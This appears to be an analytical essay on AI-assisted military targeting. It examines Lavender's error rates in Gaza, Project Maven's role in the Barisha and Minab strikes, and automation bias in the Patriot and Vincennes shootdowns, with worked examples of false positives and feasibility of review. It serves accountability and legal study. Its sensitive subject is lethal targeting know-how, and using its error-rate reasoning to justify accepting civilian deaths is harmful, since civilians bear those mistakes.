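The second reading would make the list implausibly long. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people belonged to the two military wings and Lavender had wrongly marked a tenth of the rest, it would have produced 226,000 false positives, six times as many names as the longest list contained. The officers also said that staff took their sample from people the system had already selected, which supports the first reading. Ismailovic therefore calculates that about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not members.

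On these assumptions, Lavender wrongly marked about 0.16 per cent of civilians. The weaker version of SKYNET had a similar false-positive rate, but couriers were so rare that nearly all its alarms would probably have been wrong. Hamas, by contrast, had tens of thousands of militants in a small territory, by the IDF's account.

The figure of 3,700 may still be too low. According to +972 Magazine, the staff checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police officers and other civilians. The legal test is whether a person belonged to the armed wing or was taking a direct part in the fighting, so if checkers counted affiliated police officers as correct results, the sample would have overstated the list's accuracy under that test. It is also unclear whether the staff used any information that Lavender had not already processed.

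The sample tested the list at one threshold, which officers later changed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the list had 20,000 names when staff checked it, and 2,000 of them were wrong. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people. These people look less like known militants than the first 20,000, so a larger share of them will be civilians, perhaps 30 per cent. The list now has 37,000 names, of which 7,100, or 19 per cent, are wrong. An officer who still relied on the sample's 10 per cent error rate would expect 3,700 wrong names.

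B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October. His point is reasonable, since grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgement. But there is no published error rate for Israeli analysts doing the same work, so it is impossible to say whether Lavender did better. Knowing the average error rate also doesn't remove the duty to do what is feasible to verify each target.

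### Why checking for a man proves so little

Under the same assumption of 40,000 members, a person picked at random in Gaza has a 1.7 per cent chance of being a member. If the person is male, the chance is about 3.5 per cent, since roughly half the population is male and nearly all members are men. Confirming that someone is male therefore provides almost no evidence that he is a fighter.

The check helps somewhat more if the list includes women by mistake. If a fifth of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, the check would remove 740 people and cut the share of wrong names from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. Every wrongly marked man would still pass. If Lavender already gave women lower scores, the list would contain fewer of them and the check would achieve even less.

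The check is a crude test of whether the suspected Hamas member still has his phone. An analyst who hears a woman may realize that the man has given the phone to his wife, but would not notice if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said such handovers happened often, that the new owner would then be bombed in his house with his family, and that these cases accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

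### From a listed name to a house

Little is known about how "Where's Daddy?" located people. +972 Magazine's sources describe trouble working out whose phone was whose, and Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warned that Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Washington Post reported another method, in which soldiers obtained live photographs of people in their homes, by means its source would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. According to the Israeli news site Ynetnews, three anonymous officials also confirmed to *The New York Times* that Israel used facial recognition in Gaza.

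The soldier who described the photographs thought the matches were accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody confirmed that the people pictured were still active members.

Errors in classification and matching compound, as they did in the imaginary list of River Brigade members. The table shows the combined result when classification is 90 per cent accurate, as in the sample, and when it is 81 per cent accurate, as in the invented example after officers lowered the threshold. Israel has published no matching rates, so those in the table are also invented.

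| Names that are right | Strikes that reach a real member if matching is 99% accurate | If matching is 95% accurate | If matching is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 86% | 72% |
| 81% | 80% | 77% | 65% |

This assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, but they may not be, because a second-hand phone can cause either. It causes a classification error if its history leads Lavender to mark the new owner as a militant, and the tracking software may then find him easily. It causes a matching error if Lavender correctly marks the old owner and the tracking software follows the phone to someone else.

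B.'s remark about phones therefore matters for the 10 per cent figure. If staff checked only whether each name in the sample belonged to someone in Hamas, they would have missed cases where someone else was using that person's phone. If B. is also right that handed-on phones caused most of the mistakes, there must have been more of these cases than wrong names, and more than a fifth of the attacks may have gone to the wrong person. If staff instead traced who was using each phone, the 10 per cent may already include most of these cases. It is unclear from the published accounts which check staff made.

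A strike could miss its target even when the name and address were correct. According to +972 Magazine, on several occasions the target was not in the house when the bomb fell, because officers had not checked in real time that he was still there.

### Precautions before the reviewer

Wolf uses Lavender as an example without accepting that the reports about it are accurate. He argues that lawyers have focused on how much time the person at the end of the process has and how much that person trusts the machine, and have neglected precautions that others can take earlier.

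According to B., officers lowered the threshold because they had run out of targets. That shortage was not evidence that the added names were correct. Wolf's argument seems to imply that staff should have taken a new sample each time they lowered it.

Another is the choice of features. Developers could use a more complex combination that marks fewer civilians, even if it takes longer to calculate. They can also include features that count against membership. In Gaza, a record of working for the civil defence service might have been such a feature.

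The training data needs similar care. In Wolf's example, most of the known fighters in the data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another, so the program learns to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter and becomes more likely to mark civilians from the first group. If Lavender's training data included civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives, it had the same fault, with occupation in place of ethnicity. A reviewer who sees one name at a time would struggle to notice this, but removing the workers from the data would correct it for everyone.

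For matching, a state can use a feature tied directly to the person, such as a face, instead of a proxy such as a phone, and can require a closer match. Either choice may mean missing some real targets. Wolf also allows for limits on whether to use a system at all. If a system marks an extremely high proportion of civilians and its reviewers do not correct this, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids whatever the military benefit.

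These precautions depend on knowing the error rate in actual use. Sylvia suggests feeding the results of strikes back into such systems, but saw no sign that the IDF was learning from its strikes. +972 Magazine's sources said the army had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. If so, the army gave up one of the best ways to find out how often Lavender was wrong.

### What was feasible?

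One officer who defended the system said there is no time in war to build a case against every junior militant, so an army has to accept a margin of error. Another, quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, said that having people review every target was "not feasible at all".

The numbers support only part of this defence. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If they shared the reviews equally, each would spend about 41 minutes on them. At 15 minutes per name, the reviews would take 9,250 hours, or about 31 hours per soldier. At five hours per name, they would take more than 600 hours per soldier, or about seven weeks of twelve-hour days.

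Soldiers therefore could not have fully investigated everyone in the opening weeks, but they probably could have spent 15 minutes on each name. This estimate favors the critics, since the same soldiers also vetted buildings and the list kept changing. But B.'s own figures also suggest there was time for longer checks. Sixty checks at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so he spent little of his day deciding whether people were militants.

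Under Wolf's test, whether a longer check was feasible depends partly on the military disadvantage of making it. One officer called junior militants "garbage targets", and three said the army used only unguided bombs on them because it did not want to waste expensive ones. These remarks suggest that the army would have lost little by spending 15 minutes establishing who each man was.

The reply is that thousands of junior fighters together are an army, and Israeli soldiers would soon have to face them on the ground. Killing them quickly may have saved some of those soldiers. This is a legitimate military consideration under the law and would justify working fast and accepting more mistakes than in peacetime. It is much harder to see how it could justify a check that could not detect when a man had been wrongly marked. Mimran and Dahan, who are more sympathetic to the IDF than most academic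 writers on Lavender, also worry that the speed of such systems may prevent commanders from doing everything feasible, though they think the later stages of review address this.

### Mistaken targets and accepted bystanders

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked, a decision that probably killed many more people than misidentification did. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and later rose again. For a senior commander it could exceed 100. Mimran told The Washington Post that in 2014 Israel had accepted one civilian death for a high-level target.

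The IDF denies using fixed allowances. It says its procedures require commanders to weigh military advantage against expected civilian harm for each strike individually, and it denies having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Suppose the officers are right and the army bombs 100 homes, killing one listed man and ten relatives in each. If a tenth of the names are wrong, the dead are 90 militants and their 900 relatives, plus ten men mistaken for militants and their 100 relatives. Perfect identification would have saved 110 people. The militants' 900 relatives would still have died, because commanders chose to attack men at home and accepted the deaths of their families.

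The law treats the killing of a civilian mistaken for a fighter differently from the killing of bystanders. The mistaken civilian should not have been a target, and the question is whether the attacker did everything feasible to find out who he was. For bystanders, the question is whether the expected deaths were excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the attacker took feasible steps to reduce them, such as striking the target somewhere else. If the attacker has the wrong man, killing him and his family brings no military advantage, but the law judges the commander on the information available before the strike.

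This is good evidence that commanders' rules matter more than software, at least for the number of deaths. But Lavender may also have raised that number by supplying thousands more names and therefore thousands more homes to target. Sylvia concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. Ismailovic is more cautious and says nobody can know whether the destruction would have been as great without AI.

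Software could also help estimate how many bystanders were present. A soldier told The Washington Post that, in a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit estimated the share of residents who remained by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby mast by the district's usual population. If the share was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the proposed strike could go to a commander.

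The method missed phones that were switched off or out of power, and children who did not own one. If a district normally has 1,000 residents and the mast detects 200 phones, the program reports 20 per cent occupancy and shows green. But if a third of the phones still there have no power and half the people there are children without phones, 600 residents are at home. The soldier said that without AI the military might have telephoned people to ask whether they were in, which would have been far slower but more accurate.

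## Project Maven: the strikes at Barisha and Minab

Lavender worked from records of how people lived, while Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, started with images. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed far more than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon set up the project in 2017 to have software go through the footage first. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir soon became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the backlog with the satellite company Maxar's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from its satellites.

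Project Maven is the whole programme, including the models that search images. The Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that shows those models' results on a map with other intelligence. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that it now has roughly 80,000, because Palantir says the number doubles every six months.

### What a detection establishes

Developers train an image model on pictures in which people have marked the vehicles, ships or buildings. The model then scans new footage and labels any object that looks enough like the marked examples. The Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around it. Here too, a threshold sets how close the match must be, and if it is low, the model also picks out sheds that look like trucks from above.

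A correct detection establishes that an object of a certain kind was in a certain place when the camera passed over. That nearly settles whether forces may attack a missile launcher, much as a uniform does for a soldier, but it settles almost nothing for a van, because the law depends on who is inside and what they are doing. Suppose a valley contains 1,000 vans and pickups, 20 of them carrying fighters, and the model detects all 1,000 without error. Someone who chose one of its yellow boxes at random would still have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding fighters, and recognising vans better would not change that.

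The platform adds other information to the detections. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. These can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and the map also shows friendly forces. Staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

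From the same screen, a user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The platform later added large language models, and during the Iran war it used Anthropic's Claude. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out, partly over contract terms that barred Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within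 six months.

These figures all measure speed. CSIS also says the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no data on how often the resulting identifications are correct.

This is hard to judge partly because the map combines very different kinds of information. A yellow box shows what a model has just found in an image, and the strike at Barisha began with a detection of this kind. The strike at Minab began with a target list, whose entries show what somebody decided about a place, perhaps years ago.

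### Barisha, October 2019

In October 2019 American special forces raided a compound in the Syrian village of Barisha, where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, was hiding. About 300 metres away, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were driving their friend Barakat, 35, home from the olive press where all three worked. They had stopped on the road for coffee. Helicopters attacked the vehicle and killed both Qurmos. Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

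AI's role became public only with Manson's book. Shabibi (2026) repeats the account in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

If this account is accurate, the software correctly identified a vehicle, and a person wrongly treated the men inside as enemies. It isn't publicly known what else the commander knew about the vehicle or how long he had to decide. He had troops on the ground and good reason to fear that Islamic State would send help, so a vehicle moving nearby at night would have worried any commander.

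Maven still affected what happened to the three men. Nobody had noticed them, and without the yellow box they might have driven home, though somebody might also have spotted their vehicle a minute later, with less time to think. Once Maven detected the vehicle, a person had to decide quickly whether the men were a threat. A vehicle may look more threatening when a system for finding enemy vehicles has picked it out, though nobody has shown this. The earlier warning could also have protected the men if the commander had used the extra time to watch the vehicle or stop it.

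The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

### Somalia, before and after

One strike can't show whether Maven made targeting better or worse overall. To find out, Shabibi looked at Somalia, where the United States had carried out raids and drone strikes for more than a decade, mostly against the armed group al-Shabaab. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Its developers had already trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the system, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

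Airwars and The Intercept published the analysis jointly on 18 November 2026. The Intercept's version is Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The analysis found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven had made strikes more accurate or less harmful.

The increase doesn't show that Maven caused the harm, because the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, exempting strikes there from Obama's 2013 rules. Strikes then rose from about 35 in 2017 to more than 60 in 2019.

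A rise in total civilian harm is compatible with software that helps, does nothing or makes matters worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 30 strikes a year and a fifth of them harm civilians, which makes six harmful strikes. The number of strikes then doubles to 60. If better identification cuts the harmful share to 15 per cent, there will be nine harmful strikes, although each strike has become safer. If the software does nothing and the looser rules raise the share to 30 per cent, there will be 18.

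To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Outside researchers cannot do this because the military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. The analysis is therefore weak evidence against Maven, but it is a fair response to the claim that Maven has already been shown to save lives. The Pentagon has not published its records that could support that claim.

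### How a school stayed on the target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead. Sources also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an early legal analysis, describes three. After the first, the principal moved the surviving pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

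The school building had once belonged to the base next door, which the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard still used. Between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off, took down the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. Satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school appeared on Google Maps, and The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the material about it that anyone could have found online.

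The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the American military with intelligence on foreign forces, still listed the building as part of the base. The error arose because Central Command's officers took their coordinates from that entry, which had once been correct but was out of date.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, that tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors pointed out long-standing faults in 2020.

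This record's condition was probably not unusual. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. Then Trump made the navy one of the war's main targets, and entries that few people had needed suddenly became important.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials passed over them for "expediency". Analysts could not update everything before the war began. The sources described the alerts as concerning old records in general, and nobody has reported an alert that there was a school at Minab.

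Staff can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out this step.

The ordinary safeguards would not have helped much, even if the people applying them were careful, because they relied on the same false entry. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will conclude that it is a lawful target. An officer who estimates civilian casualties will expect few in a military building. Just Security makes this point about the legal review, and it also applies to the casualty estimate.

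Checking the targets beforehand seems to have been feasible. If an analyst needs two hours to examine a recent satellite image of a site and search for it online, which is a generous guess, checking 1,000 targets for the first day would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. That is a lot of work, especially if most of the other targets also need fresh intelligence, but the United States chose when the war would begin, and the buildings would stay where they were. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker excuse here than in Gaza in October 2023, where the army was responding to an attack and looking for people who moved.

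### The argument over blame

For months, public debate about Minab focused mostly on whether AI had chosen the school. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the strike on the people who compile target lists. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. They added that software might well have caught the mistake, since it can compare old and new images and search far more material than a person can.

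The strongest evidence on the other side comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what they told Bloomberg. They described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and overreliance on Maven by some Central Command staff. The military's records listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered it into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

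Maven seems to have ranked a list on which people had already put the school, so "recommended" may overstate what the software did. None of these accounts indicates that Maven identified the building as a naval facility. Pentagon officials say that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. The Decoder's statement that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day is hard to reconcile with this, unless "suggested" also means ranking or summarising existing targets.

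The more serious allegation is that some staff expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why they thought it would. If it had no such function, it would have raised no flag whether the site was a barracks, a school or an empty field. But someone who believes the software is checking will take the absence of a flag as a sign that the record is sound, and will have less reason to open a current satellite image. This is a more basic problem than automation bias, because the staff were relying on a check that did not exist.

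CNN's sources and Bloomberg's describe different failures. The problem was haste if the targeting platform warned that its records were old and officials went ahead, but misplaced trust if staff were waiting for a warning that never came. Both may have happened, involving different people using different systems. Only the full report could show which failure mattered more for this building.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. That may be an accurate description of the contracts. But after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with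 the work said they had already caught some. The check was therefore technically possible, but nobody had asked for it or supplied it before the war.

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry, but it is very likely correct, and no serious account contradicts it. It does not explain why a school was struck, however. Albergotti's military experts said that staff would have taken the site off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, so with a correct database entry, the same officers following the same procedure would have spared the school and its children. Whoever approved the strike was approving an attack on a site listed as a naval building.

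Minab therefore supports the claim that identification can settle who dies before anyone approves an attack, but it is poor evidence that a machine made the identification. People classified the building, and other people failed to correct the entry. The military made a similar mistake in Belgrade in 1999 by relying on an outdated map, before it had anything like Maven. The software's contribution was probably speed. CSIS says the 1,000 targets of the first day were ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. With a tenth of the capacity, commanders would have had to postpone most of the list, and somebody might have looked at the school in the meantime. But the school might still have been among the first hundred targets, because the navy was a priority.

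Just Security suggests that Maven may also have contributed by giving an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence", which fits what Bloomberg's sources said about the staff. Many analysts would be cautious about a ten-year-old entry in a 1980s database, but they might not be if it appeared near the top of a freshly ranked list.

Staff cuts also mattered. Bloomberg reported that the teams across the Defense Department that work to limit civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. They might not have spotted the school, but their job was to find out where civilians are, which would have given them a reason to look beyond the target file. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.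 He also said that targeting had withered as a career, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

### The UN mission and the unpublished report

On 17 September 2026 a fact-finding mission on Iran, appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike on the school and, the same day, another on a sports facility in the city of Lamerd, and that both were war crimes (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, so it is hard to dismiss the report as a defence of Tehran.

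Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school itself was the intended point of impact. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. This agrees with what American officials have said privately about the outdated entry. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) adds that the experts considered the school clearly identifiable.

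The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". It believed those responsible knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Just Security argued earlier that a mistake caused by outdated records, where nobody in the chain knew about the school, falls well short of a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which requires intent and knowledge.

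This disagreement is partly about whether recklessness is legally enough and partly about what people knew. Just Security's analysis, published before CNN reported that officials had passed over warnings, said that evidence of specific warnings could change the result for commanders. General alerts about old records are some evidence of recklessness, because an officer who knows that many entries are years out of date and attacks without checking has accepted that some of them may be wrong. But such alerts do not show that anyone knew about this school.

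The mission has little basis for saying more. Its chair, Sara Hossain, described its evidence in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026): interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, photographs, video, expert advice and 75 documents from the Iranian government. Much of that concerned the repression of protests. The investigators had no access to Iran, and American targeting files were not among the sources she listed. They could establish what hit the school and how the building looked from above, but had to infer what the people who targeted it were thinking.

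The people with direct evidence have published nothing. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit. Trump first blamed Iran, and later said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Experts identified Tomahawk missiles from video and fragments, and Iran is not known to have any. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN findings without addressing the evidence about the building. The State Department's reason was that the United States had left the Human Rights Council.

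The Pentagon's inquiry began in March with interviews of service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats a CNN report that the department delayed part of the work. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported growing pressure from Congress in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date by the 26th, and two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date when Petraeus spoke on 23 October.

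The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from unnamed officials describing a report that has not yet been published. They were involved in the review, so their account is better informed than most, and they blame intelligence and images as well as software. Some may have had reasons to prefer an explanation that blames a contractor's product, and Palantir has an obvious interest in one that doesn't.

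### More checking by machine

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office that runs Maven to make dozens of changes to the platform after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source material, such as public information about civilian activity near a target, and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

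Maven did not classify the school, but later versions will help identify buildings. That would probably have helped at Minab. The school was on Google Maps and had its own website, so a program that compared each target with public sources would have had a good chance of finding the conflict. Wolf considers this kind of independent check promising. A false alarm also does less harm here than in a search for targets. If the software wrongly flags a barracks as a possible school, an analyst spends an hour checking it.

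The benefit depends on how people respond once the software is checking. Staff trusted a check that did not exist, so they will presumably trust a real one. Suppose a list has 10,000 sites, of which 100 are out of date, and reviewers working alone would catch half, leaving 50. If software catches 80 of the 100, and reviewers trust it so much that they catch only a tenth of the remaining 20, then 18 errors get through. If the software catches only 40 and reviewers again catch a tenth of the rest, 54 get through, slightly more than without the software. These figures are invented. Central Command has published no real ones, so it is impossible to know which case Maven resembles.

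Language models can also generate false information, whereas the software at Minab passed on an old suspicion. In an episode that came to light in September, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly indicated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The American military nearly boarded the ship.

A flag also has to reach someone who will act on it. The analyst's 2019 note was correct but led to no action. Maven still cannot correct the military's master databases, so when an analyst corrects an error on the platform, the original entry may remain unchanged for the next person who searches those databases for targets.

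## Whether people catch a machine's wrong identification

The detection rate, the share of false positives that reviewers catch, is easier to study in air defence than in air strikes, because investigators know which aircraft a missile hit and can usually find out what was on the operators' screens.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado strike aircraft as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

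A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles fired on an aircraft that their radar displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The aircraft was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) set should have answered an electronic challenge automatically with a code, but no reply came.

The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the symbol on the crew's display, but it was not new evidence, because the Patriot's software had already counted it as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the two men aboard did not know. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory cause, although a set without power might not have answered in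 that mode either.

The other evidence against the Tornado was its flight path, which met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the jet came in to land. The criteria were broad enough to cover the many types of these missiles available around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Seeing the wider air picture or waiting longer might have exposed the mistake. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture. The inquiry thought that with it they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Tornado's path was also changing, so the system would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited. But Patriot training taught crews to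 react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Saying that this crew trusted a machine too much is therefore a little unfair. Kahn and colleagues point out that when standing procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. That fits the Tornado case well. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators also found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

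### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people over the Strait of Hormuz. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced radar and weapons-control system of its kind. Writers on automation often cite the shootdown as the opposite of the Tornado case. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result.

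The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not support that description. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was still a matter for human judgement.

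According to the ship's data tapes, Aegis tracked an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet and sent a single IFF code, 6760 in Mode III. An airliner behaves this way, but the track wasn't proof, because military aircraft can also use Mode III and a fighter can climb along a civilian airway. Captain William Rogers also had reasons to expect an attack. His ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to the airport the aircraft had left, and nobody aboard the aircraft answered his warnings.

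The crew first logged the aircraft as "unknown-assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the sailor supervising identification saw a military code, 1100 in Mode II, and announced an F-14, because Iranian F-14s were known to use that code. The main system attached each IFF reply to a particular track, but he had seen the code on a separate indicator that showed replies from whatever distance the operator had set. He had selected the airliner as it took off, then left the setting on the airport for almost 90 seconds as the plane flew away. The investigators concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried signals unusually far. The code was probably genuine, but he matched it to the wrong aircraft. Another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen.

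After that, several people perceived things that were not happening. The sailor who passed on range and altitude reported, yelling by the end, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress who is certain what is happening unconsciously distorts information that does not fit. The captain's adviser on air threats could have read the altitude on his console, but passed on the false report without looking. He told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain relied on what he heard because his large screens could not show altitude in real time.

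One officer did jump up and say it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and fired about three minutes later.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's main computer system. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that any of the mistakes changed the result. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the decisive identification was the first, which the crew entered by default before they had any evidence about the type of aircraft.

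The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. The navy historian Samuel Cox writes in *The Fog of War* (2018) that the frigate's commander, David Carlson, judged from the steady climb and the lack of fighter radar signals that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the cruiser's better radar gave its crew a better picture. The radar did provide a better picture, but the crew were not using it.

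Cox also offers an explanation for the reports of a descent. The ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The computers then changed it to 4131, the number it had on Sides, and gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 inquiry ruled out a crossover of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But its timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch, when that track was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. This supports Cox's account, though it would hardly explain why the altitude reports continued until the missiles were launched.

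### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a machine's wrong output, as the Patriot crew did. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which someone rejects a machine's output that they should accept.

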